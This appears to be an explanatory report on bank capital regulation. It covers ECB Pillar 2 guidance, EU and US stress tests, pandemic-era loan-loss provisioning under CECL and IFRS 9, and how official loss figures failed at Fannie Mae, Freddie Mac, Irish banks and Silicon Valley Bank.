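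| | Pillar 2 requirement | Pillar 2 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Expected and unexpected losses that provisions and the minimum miss | Losses in a stress scenario |
| Position | Below the buffers | Above the buffers |
| Capital | At least 56.25% CET1 and 75% Tier 1 | CET1 only |
| After a shortfall | Breach of a legal requirement | Closer supervision, with no automatic limits on payouts |
| Disclosure | Banks must disclose it | Banks need not disclose it |

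P2R affects dividends even at a bank that meets it, because it raises the CET1 ratio at which the buffers begin and so the ratio at which the payout limits start. A bank that misses only its guidance is still above that ratio, and Article 104b provides that such a shortfall does not trigger the limits. The ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025) confirms that no automatic action follows. Instead, the ECB's Supervisory Board examines each case and decides whether to act. Danièle Nouy, when she chaired that board, wrote that a bank in this position should expect closer supervision and measures to rebuild its capital (GlobalCapital's *Pillar 2*).

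Guidance can also become a requirement. If a bank repeatedly fails to meet its guidance, the supervisor must impose a P2R under Article 104a and state specifically why guidance is no longer enough.

### From a fall in CET1 to guidance

The ECB has used the same two-step method since 2021. It first places each bank in one of four buckets according to the largest fall in its CET1 ratio during the adverse scenario. Each bucket has a range of possible guidance. The bank's supervisory team then chooses a figure, normally within that range, after considering the bank's circumstances. According to the ECB's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025), these may include assets the bank has sold since the test began and the year when its capital was lowest.

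BNP Paribas disclosed that it was in the lowest bucket for 2026, with a range of 0% to 1% of RWA (Particle.news, *ECB Sets 2025 SREP Capital Bars as BNP Paribas, Societe Generale and KBC Disclose Buffers*). When the method was new, Risk.net's *EU banks get first taste of new stress test-driven buffer regime* found that more than half of the tested banks would be in a range of 0.5% to 2%. The ranges overlap so that a bank just past a boundary does not face a sudden jump. The top bucket has no formal cap, but the ECB said in *Capital* (2021) that it did not expect to give any bank more than 4.5%.

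Take the bank from the US example, whose CET1 ratio falls from 12.0% to 9.2% under stress. Suppose that the ECB places it in the lowest bucket and its supervisory team settles on guidance of 0.8%. The bank also has a P2R of 2.1%, the euro area average, of which about 1.2% must be CET1. Leaving out the extra buffers that many banks have for systemic importance or for a credit boom, its CET1 needs are:

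| Layer | Share of RWA | CET1 ratio needed in total | If the bank falls below the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4.5% | 4.5% | Breach of the minimum |
| P2R, CET1 part | 1.2% | 5.7% | Breach of a legal requirement |
| Conservation buffer | 2.5% | 8.2% | Limits on dividends, buybacks and bonuses |
| Guidance | 0.8% | 9.0% | Case-by-case review |

If the bank's actual ratio dropped to 8.6%, it could still pay dividends but would have to explain the drop to its supervisors. At 7.5%, it could pay out at most 40% of its profits.

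KBC, a Belgian bank, disclosed a CET1 requirement of 10.85%, guidance of 1.00% and a CET1 ratio of 14.6%, which left it 2.75 points above the requirement and guidance combined. Guidance of 1.00% could be the top of the lowest range or fall in the lower half of the next one. The figure therefore reflects the supervisors' judgement as well as the stress test.

### The 2025 stress test

The EBA coordinates an EU-wide stress test every two years. The 2025 test covered 64 banks that together held 75% of EU banking assets, from 17 countries in the EU and European Economic Area. In the adverse scenario, geopolitical tensions worsen, countries raise tariffs, and supplies of energy and other goods are disrupted. EU output falls by a cumulative 6.3% over 2025–2027 in this scenario, according to Za and Koranyi, reporting for Reuters.

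In the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (2025), the banks projected combined losses of €547 billion and a fall in their CET1 ratio of 3.7 percentage points, to about 12%. Every bank stayed above its CET1 minimum and P2R, but one breached its requirement for the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures without weighting them by risk.

The ECB tested 45 smaller euro area banks alongside the 51 in the EBA's sample. Losses at the 96 banks were €628 billion, up from €548 billion in the 2023 test, and their CET1 ratio fell by 4.0 points to 12.0% (ECB (2025)). Yet the average guidance for 2026 fell from 1.3% of RWA to 1.1%. The ECB explains that banks' high profits in 2024 cushioned the larger losses. Higher income can also outweigh higher loan losses in the US test.

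European banks also include in their projections the dividends they would pay in the scenario, while the Federal Reserve leaves dividends out. In 2025 the projected dividends were so far below their 2024 level that the fall in CET1 was 2.7 points smaller. The European result therefore depends on banks cutting dividends in a recession.

Guidance averages 1.1%, but it comes on top of buffers that banks must already have. The conservation buffer alone provides 2.5 points, so the two together total 3.6 points, close to the projected fall of 4.0 points.

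The test can also affect the binding requirement. Supervisors score the accuracy and timeliness of each bank's data and how well it responds to questions. These scores feed into the bank's governance assessment, which helps determine P2R, according to the ECB's *Frequently asked questions on the 2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025). A bank that submits poor data may therefore face a higher legal requirement, in addition to any guidance, which generally rises with its projected losses.

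A single scenario cannot expose every weakness, so the ECB also requires banks to run their own tests. In 2026 it asked 110 banks to run a reverse stress test using a geopolitical scenario that would lower their CET1 ratio by at least three percentage points (FIS's *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks*). Because that exercise fixes the loss in advance, the ECB cannot use the results to sort banks into the four buckets.

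### Changes to the requirement and the buffers

The ECB has revised its method for P2R while keeping the one for guidance. It planned to use the new method in the 2026 SREP, and the resulting requirements would take effect on 1 January 2027 (iason (2025)). Under the old method, supervisors started largely from the bank's own estimate of the capital it needed for each risk. That estimate will now serve only as background, according to Deloitte's *Unpicking the ECB's new methodology for setting Pillar Two requirements*. The ECB does not expect abrupt changes. P2R has moved by less than 0.05 points a year on average since 2020 (KPMG's *Reforming add-ons*).

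A larger change would need new legislation. In December 2025, the ECB recommended having fewer elements in the capital framework (*Governing Council proposes simplification of EU banking rules*, 2025). According to a summary by Management Solutions (2025), the existing buffers would merge into two, one that authorities could release in a downturn and one that they could not. Guidance would remain separate. The proposal would make the binding layers easier to follow without changing how stress results enter the total.

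### The UK buffer

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's bank supervisor, similarly sets a "PRA buffer" for each bank, based on the Bank of England's stress test and the bank's own tests. The buffer covers the part of the stress loss that the general buffers do not. A bank that draws on it faces closer supervision but no automatic payout limits, and the PRA expects banks to keep its size confidential. Unlike the ECB, the Bank of England compares stress-test results with a published hurdle rate, and a bank that falls below it may have to strengthen its capital.

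Alvarez & Marsal's *2025 EBA Stress Test* (2025) calculates that the CET1 ratio fell by an average of 3.0 percentage points in the EU test, against 3.4 in the then-latest UK test and 1.8 in the US one. The scenarios and methods differ, so these numbers do not show whose banks are safest.

### Whether the stress figure should bind

In the example, the European bank has a conservation buffer of 2.5% and guidance of 0.8%, for a total of 3.3%. Under the US formula, the same bank has a stress capital buffer of 3.4%. The totals are similar, but in Europe the stress test affects only the 0.8 percentage points of guidance, which are not binding.

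A worse test result can automatically limit a bank's payouts in the United States but not in Europe. Suppose the bank's CET1 ratio falls by 3.8 points in the scenario instead of 2.8, and its actual ratio is 8.5%. In the United States, ignoring the planned two-year averaging, its buffer rises to 4.4% and its requirement to 8.9%, so it may pay out no more than 60% of recent profits. In Europe the binding level stays at 8.2%. The ECB might raise the bank's guidance to 1.5%, leaving it 1.2 points below the 9.7% that supervisors expect, but it could keep paying dividends unless the ECB decided to stop it.

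One argument for the European approach is that a binding figure gives banks more reason to game the test. This matters more in Europe because banks there produce the projections themselves. The ECB checks them and imposes some conservative assumptions, such as that defaulted loans never recover, but a bank still has room to be optimistic. Under a formula, every tenth of a point it cut from its projected loss would lower its requirement by the same amount. Under the bucket method, the supervisory team may give it the same guidance despite the lower loss. Banks still prefer lower guidance, so this weakens the incentive without removing it.

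The other argument against a binding figure is that the figure itself is uncertain. Figueres and colleagues found that even which of two scenarios ranks as more severe can depend on the method. An automatic cut in dividends is hard to defend when it rests on a half-point difference that could have come from the choice of scenario or model. Supervisors who exercise judgement can discount a result they distrust. A binding figure also gives banks a stronger claim to inspect and contest the calculation, as US banks did when they sued the Federal Reserve.

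The first argument for a binding figure is credibility. In a recession, a supervisor may hesitate to act because intervening could frighten investors and many banks may be in trouble at once. A binding rule takes effect without the supervisor having to decide. Europe has reason to worry about credibility, since Irish banks passed its 2010 stress test only months before Ireland needed a rescue. Discretion also makes it harder to treat banks alike. When the bucket method appeared, banks complained that it left supervisors too much latitude and could lead to different standards across the euro area (*ECB's stress capital buffer still a 'black box'*). The revised SREP guidelines from the EBA (2026) mainly aim to treat similar banks equivalently.

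A binding rule does not guarantee prompt action. The Federal Reserve froze its binding buffers in 2026, while the ECB reset its non-binding guidance after the 2025 stress test.

The second reason to prefer a binding figure is market discipline, the pressure that investors put on a weak bank. The Federal Reserve publishes each bank's buffer, so investors can work out how close the bank is to its payout limits. In Europe they can see how much capital a large bank would lose under stress, but often not how much guidance the supervisor sets as a result. Andrea Enria, a former European bank supervisor, argued that authorities should publish both P2R and P2G so that investors receive all the information at once (GlobalCapital's *Enria is right*). Investors might then punish any bank below its guidance, which would make the guidance binding in practice. Some banks, such as KBC, have already disclosed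 their figures, which weakens the case for keeping the rest confidential.

Experience does not settle the dispute, because few banks have come close to their guidance. Only six euro area banks were below it at the end of 2021, when the ECB was explicitly allowing this, and their problems predated the pandemic (Finextra's *ECB lifts banks capital requirement on concerns over credit risk and governance*). Banks may have treated the guidance as a requirement, or they may just have had plenty of capital. By mid-2025 the average CET1 ratio was 16.1%, against 11.2% for requirements and guidance combined, so for most banks it made little difference to payouts whether the last percentage point or so was legally binding.

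## What the three figures did in the 2020 pandemic

The 2020 pandemic was the first global downturn in which banks provided for expected losses. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.7% in April, the highest rate since the Second World War. Banks under IFRS 9 had used that standard for two years by then, but the largest US banks had adopted CECL only on 1 January.

### Provisions rose before losses did

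In *New Accounting Framework Faces Its First Test*, Loudis, Pechenik and colleagues (2021) compared the US banks that adopted CECL in January 2020, which held 78% of the country's bank loans, with banks that still followed the incurred-loss rule. The table uses quarterly data that the Federal Reserve (2021) published with the study, with allowances indexed to 100 at the end of 2019.

| Date | Allowances, CECL banks | Allowances, incurred-loss banks | Unemployment (quarterly average) |
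|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 100 | 100 | 4% |
| 1 January 2020 | 136 | 100 | – |
| March 2020 | 170 | 111 | 4% |
| June 2020 | 214 | 125 | 13% |
| September 2020 | 214 | 132 | 9% |
| December 2020 | 205 | 135 | 7% |
| June 2021 | 165 | 129 | 6% |

The jump on 1 January came from the change of standard alone, at a time when the economic outlook was good. By June the CECL banks had added about 76 more points. The other banks added 25 points according to the study's quarterly data, or 32 according to its text. The two groups lend to different customers, so the standard may not explain the whole gap.

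US banks' provisions rose from $12.8 billion in the second quarter of 2019 to $61.9 billion a year later, and their combined profit fell from $62.5 billion to $18.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 Impact on the Banking Industry*. The FDIC attributed $56.3 billion of the 2020 provisions to banks using CECL.

Few loans had gone bad by then. Net charge-offs, the loans that banks write off minus what they later recover, ran at an annual rate of 0.57% in that quarter, only 0.07 percentage points higher than a year before. They came to about $15 billion, or one-fourth of the provisions. In mid-2021 the quarterly rate was still about 0.1% of loans, the same as before the pandemic. It had reached 0.9% in late 2009, and allowances had peaked only in 2010, after the 2007–09 recession was over.

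Provisions fell in the third quarter of 2020 as the economy improved (McWilliams and Ellis, 2020, *Remarks by FDIC Chairman Jelena McWilliams*). By June 2021 allowances at the CECL banks had fallen by about two thirds of their pandemic increase. Much of the reduction came from write-offs, which banks charge against the allowance, so only part of it went back into profit. Only allowances for commercial property kept rising, perhaps because offices remained empty.

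IFRS 9 banks reacted much less. The Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* finds that provisions as a share of loans rose by 6% at these banks and by 111% at banks under US rules. The report dates both increases to the second half of 2020. This is probably a mistake, because it also describes a sharp rise in the ratio in the second quarter, and 111% is close to the total US increase up to June, including the switch to CECL.

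When 200 firms weakened in the illustrative book, the IFRS 9 provision grew faster than the CECL one, but in 2020 CECL provisions grew faster. IFRS 9 banks had no change of standard that year, and supervisors discouraged them from moving loans to stage 2, where lifetime provisions begin, just because a borrower had received help.

### Support, forecast error or prudence

Losses may have fallen short of provisions because governments supported borrowers. They paid households and firms directly, and many borrowers could postpone their loan payments. Unemployment in the second quarter of 2020 was three points above its 2009–10 peak, yet charge-offs were a small fraction of what they had been then. But unemployment fell much faster, to 7% by the end of 2020, while after the financial crisis it stayed at around 9% or more for almost three years, so there would have been fewer defaults in 2020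 even without support.

Banks may also have forecast a worse recession than the one that occurred. In June 2020 the most pessimistic professional forecasters expected unemployment above 10% through much of 2021, and the most optimistic expected about 5.5%. Actual unemployment was close to the optimistic end. The provisions were not necessarily a mistake, because a provision is an average over scenarios. In the earlier three-scenario example, the bank provides $6.4 million but loses only $2.4 million if the upturn occurs, even if its weights are right.

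The third possibility is that managers added a margin for caution. In its *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020), the Federal Reserve observed that many banks were using models outside the range of data on which the models were built, and that some struggled to allow for government support. Many therefore relied on managers' judgement. Allowances fell quickly, which fits provisions that followed the economic forecast better than a lasting preference for caution. However, managers who had added a margin for uncertainty would also have removed it once the uncertainty faded.

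The comparison between the two groups of banks is good evidence that CECL made provisions react faster. It cannot separate government support from forecast error, because support reached borrowers at both groups and affected forecasts as well as losses. Researchers would need similar borrowers who received no support to separate the two.

### Why capital requirements moved less

Basel capital requirements are usually based on a probability of default that averages over good and bad years, at least in part, so they react less to a recession than provisions do. *The procyclicality of loan loss provisions* (2021), a literature review by a Basel Committee research group, identifies this as a main difference between the two measures.

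Suppose the bank with the illustrative book forecasts a PD of 2% for the remaining life of the loans but leaves its long-run average at 1%. Its CECL allowance rises from $11.2 million to $22.2 million, while the IRB requirement stays at $73.9 million. If the bank also put the 2% into the IRB formula, the requirement would rise to $91.9 million during a recession. Using an average PD avoids that increase, but the requirement then reflects little of the change in the loans' risk. Standardised risk weights do not depend on forecasts.

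Risk-weighted assets (RWA) did rise in early 2020, but for other reasons. Companies drew on their credit lines in March, and volatile markets raised capital requirements for trading. Based on the data available, the Federal Reserve assumed that corporate loans had grown by 12% in the first quarter and RWA for market risk by 30%. If the illustrative book grew by 12%, its capital requirement would rise by $8.9 million without any change in PD.

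Many authorities deliberately lowered requirements. Most countries that had set a countercyclical buffer, an extra layer of capital that authorities can release in a downturn, cut it when the pandemic began. Some also reduced other CET1 requirements. In the BIS report's regressions on about 160 banks in 23 countries, these other reductions were associated with faster lending during the pandemic. The evidence for countercyclical buffer cuts is weaker, perhaps because few countries had a buffer and the cuts were mostly small.

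### Relief from the effect of provisions on capital

Provisions reduce CET1, so a bank that provides earlier reports less capital earlier. Regulators had agreed on transitional arrangements before the pandemic to soften this effect. On 3 April 2020 the Basel Committee extended them in *Measures to reflect the impact of Covid-19* (2020). Countries could let banks add back to CET1 up to 100% of a transitional amount in 2020 and 2021, and then phase out the addition evenly over three years. The amount approximates the difference between provisions under the new standards and those under the incurred-loss rule.

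US regulators adopted the same timetable of a two-year delay and a three-year phase-out. Banks that chose the option added back the effect of adopting CECL, plus a quarter of any later increase in allowances as an estimate of the part due to CECL.

Suppose the illustrative bank had an allowance of $8.2 million under the old rule, $11.2 million on adopting CECL and $22.2 million by June 2020. Ignoring tax, the $14 million increase reduces its CET1 by the same amount. The bank then adds back the first $3 million in full and a quarter of the remaining $11 million, a total of about $5.8 million. With RWA of $1 billion, its CET1 ratio falls by about 0.8 points instead of 1.4.

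The US rule added 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to the CET1 ratio of the CECL banks as a group, according to Loudis and colleagues. To check whether this offset the effect of CECL, they used the other banks' data to estimate what the CECL banks' capital would have been under the old accounting rule. The actual ratio was within the estimated range or just below it. The BIS report puts the effect of transitional arrangements for IFRS 9 banks at about 0.3 to 0.45 percentage points.

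The add-back leaves the accounts unchanged, so investors still see the full provision. But reported CET1 then includes money that the bank expects to lose, so the Basel Committee required banks to disclose their ratios with and without the relief.

The CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, offered US banks a more drastic alternative. They could postpone CECL itself until the end of the national emergency or of the year, whichever came first (ABA Banking Journal, 2020). A bank that did so would have reported smaller provisions to investors as well.

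### Three scenarios in June and a second test in December

The Federal Reserve's 2020 stress scenario, published in February, had unemployment peaking at 10%. Actual unemployment exceeded that within two months, so Fed staff wrote three more scenarios in early April, named after the shape of the recovery. The economy rebounds quickly in the V-shaped scenario, stays depressed for longer in the U-shaped one, and enters another recession in the W-shaped one because of a second wave of infections.

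| Scenario | Peak unemployment | Loan losses over nine quarters | Lowest CET1 ratio, all banks | Lowest CET1 ratio, bank a quarter of the way up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February test | 10.0% | $430 billion (6.3% of loans) | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| V | 19.5% | $560 billion (8.2%) | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| U | 15.6% | $700 billion (10.3%) | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| W | 16.0% | $680 billion (9.9%) | 7.7% | 4.8% |

The last column shows the 25th percentile of the banks' lowest ratios. The V-shaped scenario has by far the highest unemployment but the smallest losses, because the recession is short. The W-shaped scenario reduces capital most, even though its losses are slightly smaller than in the U-shaped one, because its loan losses stay high beyond the ninth quarter and the models require an allowance for the next four quarters of losses. So even in the stress test, part of the fall in capital came from provisions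 for losses after the test period.

The scenarios left out the effect of unemployment benefits, payments to households and support for small firms, which helps to explain why actual losses were so much smaller. Net charge-offs across the banking system came to less than 1% of loans in the first six of the nine quarters.

On 25 June the Federal Reserve (2020) suspended share buybacks by large banks for the third quarter. Buybacks had recently made up about 70% of their payouts to shareholders. The Fed also barred these banks from raising dividends and limited each quarter's dividend to the bank's average quarterly profit over the previous year. These limits applied whatever a bank's capital ratio, unlike those attached to the stress capital buffer.

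The Federal Reserve set each bank's first buffer from the February test, not the new scenarios, and the requirement took effect in the fourth quarter as planned. For all banks together, the CET1 ratio fell from 12.0% to a low of 9.9% in that test, and to 7.7% in the W-shaped scenario. Using the W-shaped result would have roughly doubled the typical capital loss used to set the buffers, from 2.1 to 4.3 percentage points, during the recession the buffers were meant to help banks survive.

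In December the Federal Reserve tested the banks again, the first time it had done so twice in one year. Losses exceeded $600 billion in each of two new scenarios, and the average CET1 ratio fell from 12.2% to 9.6% in the worse one (Federal Reserve, 2020). The Fed decided not to reset the buffers. For the first quarter of 2021 it allowed buybacks again but limited buybacks and dividends together to an amount based on the past year's income.

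American Action Forum's *U.S. Banks Sufficiently Capitalized Even Against Worst-Case Coronavirus Scenarios* (2020) argued that the Federal Reserve's results did not support the June limits, because the banks had enough capital in every scenario. This is right for the industry as a whole, but several banks came close to the minimum in the two worse scenarios. The projections also excluded dividends and buybacks, which would have taken about another half a percentage point from capital ratios in the first half of 2020 alone. The results therefore supported limits on the weaker banks more strongly than a ban on buybacks by every bank.

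The decision also required judging how likely the bad scenarios were, which the test did not estimate. In December senior officials said they had no formula for deciding whether to extend the limits and would consider how certain the recovery looked (American Banker's *Fed extends dividend restrictions after stress test results* (2020)).

### Whether forward-looking provisions deepen downturns

Before the pandemic, banks had warned that CECL would make recessions worse. GARP's *CECL's downside averted for now* reports that in October 2018 the American Bankers Association told US regulators to expect allowances to spike in times of stress. Allowances did spike in the pandemic, but economists dispute whether such a spike makes banks cut lending to protect their capital, which would deepen the recession and cause more losses. They call this feedback procyclicality, though some studies use the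 word for any measure that rises and falls with the economy.

Abad and Suarez (2018), in *The Procyclicality of Expected Credit Loss Provisions*, simulated loans that move between credit grades and calculated a bank's profit and capital under several provisioning methods. The new standards recognised losses earlier but responded more strongly to changes in the economy. A bank that learns of a recession only when it starts must immediately provide for several years of extra defaults.

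Loudis and Ranish (2019), who also worked on the later pandemic study, reached the opposite conclusion, that CECL would have slightly reduced swings in lending. They estimated the allowances US banks would have had if CECL had always applied, and modelled how banks would have adjusted their lending. In their model, lending would have grown more slowly before the 2007–09 crisis and faster afterwards.

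These results differ largely because they depend on different assumptions about whether banks foresee a recession. Banks that do can build allowances while profits are still high, while banks that don't must make the whole increase during the recession. Fatouh and Giansante (2023), in *The cyclicality of bank credit losses and capital ratios*, also found in simulations that expected-loss provisioning smooths capital ratios as long as economic growth is not highly volatile. That condition did not hold in the pandemic, when US output fell by 8.9% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by 7.5% in the third.

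The Basel Committee's review covered more than 90 papers, but only five compared the new standards with the incurred-loss rule. Two suggested that the new standards were more procyclical, and three suggested the opposite. All five were still working papers, and the review warns that such studies often assume banks would not change their behaviour under the new rules. In May 2021 the review concluded that it was too early to tell which was more procyclical. Only one study in the review separated banks' willingness to lend from borrowers' demand for loans. It examined an earlier Spanish system of provisions and found that a large, unexpected increase in provisions at the height of a downturn can reduce lending and hurt borrowers.

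Loudis and colleagues looked for such an effect in US data from 2016 to mid-2021. They excluded the largest and smallest banks and compared how loan growth changed after 2019 at CECL banks and at other banks for each of five loan types. CECL raised allowances for all five types, but loan growth fell significantly only for a mixed group of consumer loans, such as car and student loans. For those loans, the two sets of banks had already been following different trends before 2020.

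The study therefore found little evidence that CECL reduced lending, but it could have missed a moderate effect. For commercial loans, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on quarterly growth runs from −1.2 to +0.2 percentage points. Most CECL banks also used the capital relief. Once the researchers adjusted allowances for it, the difference between the two groups was no longer significant for any loan type, so the study largely tested CECL without its effect on capital.

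Evidence from other countries has the same limitation. Data to mid-2020 showed that IFRS 9 banks with higher provisions had lower CET1 ratios, but only before counting the relief. The BIS report also used six regressions to test whether lending had come to depend more on banks' capital ratios, a possible sign of procyclicality. The link was stronger after IFRS 9 took effect in four of the regressions, but none showed a significant further increase during the pandemic. The commercial data set behind part of this work does not record government support, payment holidays or capital relief.

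### Where one figure affected another's decision

The expected-loss figure changed first, in the accounts for March 2020, and immediately reduced reported profits. The stress figure followed in June and led the Federal Reserve to limit payouts. The formula for unexpected loss, whose inputs were slow to change, led to no comparable decision.

Provisions also affected payouts, because the dividend limit depended on profit. Suppose the illustrative bank earns $10 million a year before provisions and normally provides $4.5 million. If it adds a further $11 million to its allowance because it expects more defaults, it reports a loss of $5.5 million and can pay no dividend, even if only the usual ten firms have failed. The capital relief does not help, because it changes CET1 but not reported income.

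Concern about capital and lending in turn affected provisions. On 20 March 2020 the ECB recommended that banks avoid "excessively procyclical assumptions" and give more weight to long-term forecasts. Two weeks later the Basel Committee told banks not to apply IFRS 9 mechanistically and to take government support into account. Counting the support made estimates more accurate if the support prevented defaults. Giving more weight to long-term forecasts is harder to justify on grounds of accuracy, since IFRS 9 requires an unbiased estimate and the near-term outlook was unusually bad. Supervisors who wanted to protect lending could have relied on the add-back to CET1, which does not change what banks tell investors about their loans.

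## Losses missed at Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2020 most of the losses that banks and supervisors had projected did not occur. In three other episodes the official figures understated losses. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, Ireland's banks in 2010 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 all looked adequately capitalised shortly before they failed or needed a rescue.

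A projected stress loss can be too low because the scenario was too mild (scenario error) or because the model underestimated the losses a given scenario would cause (model error). An analyst can separate the two by rerunning the model with the actual economic conditions. Suppose a supervisor's scenario has unemployment peaking at 8%, and the model predicts that 2% of the firms in the illustrative loan book will default in the worst year, a loss of $9 million. Unemployment then reaches 10%, 5% of the firms default, and the bank loses $22.5 million. When the analyst reruns the model with 10% unemployment, it predicts a default rate of 3% and a loss of $13.5 million. The scenario therefore accounts for $4.5 million of the error and the model for the other $9 million.

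### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and either keep them or sell them to investors with a guarantee against default. In June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US mortgage debt. A 1992 law created a supervisor for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to write the rule, which applied from the third quarter of 2002. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015), which reconstructs much of the calculation, describes the rule as the only US attempt before the financial crisis to tie capital to a supervisory stress test.

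The law required each company to have enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions, plus 30% for management and operational risk. It specified two interest-rate scenarios, and the one with the larger loss determined the requirement. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose in one scenario and fell in the other over 12 months, then stayed at its new level for nine years. It could rise to at most 175% of its recent average and fall to no less than half of it. If the average was 4%, the yield would rise to 7% in one scenario and could fall as far as 2% in the other.

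OFHEO had to find the worst credit losses among mortgages made over at least two consecutive years in neighbouring states that together had at least 5% of the US population. It chose loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma. In the stress test, house prices across the country followed the path they had taken in that region between 1984 and 1993, including an 11% fall from peak to trough.

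A statistical model calculated the losses under these conditions. For each quarter, it estimated the chance that borrowers would default or repay early, using features such as the age of the loan, its size relative to the value of the house and the probability that the house was worth less than the debt. OFHEO fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the stress test required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force, although Fannie Mae's corrected accounts later showed that its capital almost exactly equalled the requirement in 2003. The test rarely mattered because a simpler legal minimum was higher. Freddie Mac's stress-test requirement stayed below 2% of assets from 2003 to 2007, while its legal minimum was between 3% and 4.5%.

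House prices were already falling at the end of March 2008, but the test still showed that both companies had much more capital than they needed for ten years of housing stress. On 6 September the government declared them insolvent and took control of them through a legal procedure called conservatorship. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

### Model error and scenario error in the OFHEO test

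Frame and colleagues focused on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. They first ran OFHEO's published model with the house prices and interest rates that occurred, which removes any scenario error. The actual two-year default rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008, while the model's forecast was around 0.5% for both years. Over the whole crisis, defaults were four to five times the forecast.

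The researchers then re-estimated the model every quarter on the latest seven years of data. OFHEO could have done the same, which would have cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. Re-estimating helped partly because the effect of a small down payment had grown. In data from before 2000, borrowers whose loans exceeded 90% of the house's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. Adding local unemployment and county house prices to the model improved the forecasts further, but adding credit scores and loan documentation made little difference.

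Finally, they calculated the ten-year stress loss with each version of the model under two house-price paths, OFHEO's and one following the national fall of almost 18% that began after 2006. The table shows when the loss first exceeded 0.45% of the loans, the legal minimum capital for mortgage guarantees.

| Model | Date with OFHEO's price path | Date with the actual price path | Loss in the third quarter of 2008, OFHEO's path |
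|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Second quarter of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 | 3.7% |

Correcting only the house prices would have given a warning three quarters earlier, and correcting only the model would have given one five quarters earlier, so by this measure the model was the larger problem. The dates are approximate because the researchers used a commercial data set and left out the companies' other business.

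OFHEO could not have known the actual price path, as the available price indices showed no national fall of that size. The researchers do not consider a test flawed merely because events turn out worse than its scenario. They do criticise OFHEO for letting house prices rise by 2% over the first ten quarters of the test. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a mortgage, so the scenario applied no house-price stress when new loans were most vulnerable.

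Even the most accurate combination in the table gives no warning before mid-2006. It implies that the companies could have survived the same housing bust two years earlier with no capital at all, which is hard to believe. This happened because the test covered only loans the companies already had, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. The US General Accounting Office had advised OFHEO in 2002 not to include future loans, because their number and quality would be guesswork. Neither a harsher scenario nor a better default model would have captured losses on loans that the test left out.

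OFHEO had reasons not to change its model. The law required that anyone with the data could reproduce the test, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter, and a material change would have required another round of public consultation. OFHEO also depended on Congress for its annual budget, and the two companies had great influence in Congress. They spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007.

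Frame and colleagues believe that full disclosure discouraged updates to the model and would have let the companies take risks it did not capture well. This partly supports Barr's objection to publishing the Federal Reserve's models. But OFHEO was also a weak supervisor of powerful companies, so the case cannot show how much harm disclosure did by itself.

A correct result might not have prevented the crisis either. The companies would have had to raise a lot of capital quickly, charge higher fees or guarantee fewer mortgages just as house prices began to fall. The researchers note that the resulting shortage of mortgage credit could have made the crisis worse.

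### The European test of July 2010

Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed the EU-wide stress test in July 2010. In November the Irish state, which had guaranteed its banks' debts, needed a rescue from the EU and the International Monetary Fund. The test counted losses on government bonds only if a bank held them for trading, not if it planned to keep them until maturity. More seriously for Ireland, the test measured capital and did not consider what would happen if depositors and other lenders withdrew their money, as many did that autumn.

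The projected loan losses were probably too low as well. In March 2011 Ireland's central bank ran a new test and found that four banks needed another €24 billion of capital. That test used a different scenario and different loss estimates, and the economy had changed since July, so the increase does not show whether the original scenario or the original model was at fault.

### Silicon Valley Bank

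Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors. Its parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion of assets when the bank failed on 10 March 2023. In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the failure on mismanagement by the bank and a lack of forceful action by its supervisors.

The bank had invested much of its deposits in mortgage securities from the US government and its agencies. These carry little risk of default, but most of the bank's holdings paid fixed interest for ten years or more, so they lost value when market rates rose in 2022. The bonds that the group planned to hold to maturity had a duration of 6.2 years, which means their value falls by roughly 6.2% for each percentage point that rates rise (the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the review).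 The bank had also removed hedges that would have protected it, to support short-term profits (the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*). By the end of 2022 it had unrealised losses of $15 billion against $16 billion of equity, according to a teaching case from the University of Pennsylvania (2024).

Provisions and credit risk weights are not designed to capture such a loss. Suppose the illustrative bank had put its $1 billion into similar bonds instead of lending it to 1,000 firms. Provisions cover payments that borrowers fail to make, and the issuers of these bonds pay in full, so the provision is close to zero. US rules give most agency mortgage securities a risk weight of 20%, so RWA are $200 million and the minimum total capital requirement is $16 million. Neither the provision nor the capital requirement depends on market interest rates. If rates rise by 2.5 percentage points, the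 bonds lose about $155 million in value, almost ten times the capital requirement. The Basel rules leave this risk to supervisors' reviews of individual banks unless the bonds are in a trading book.

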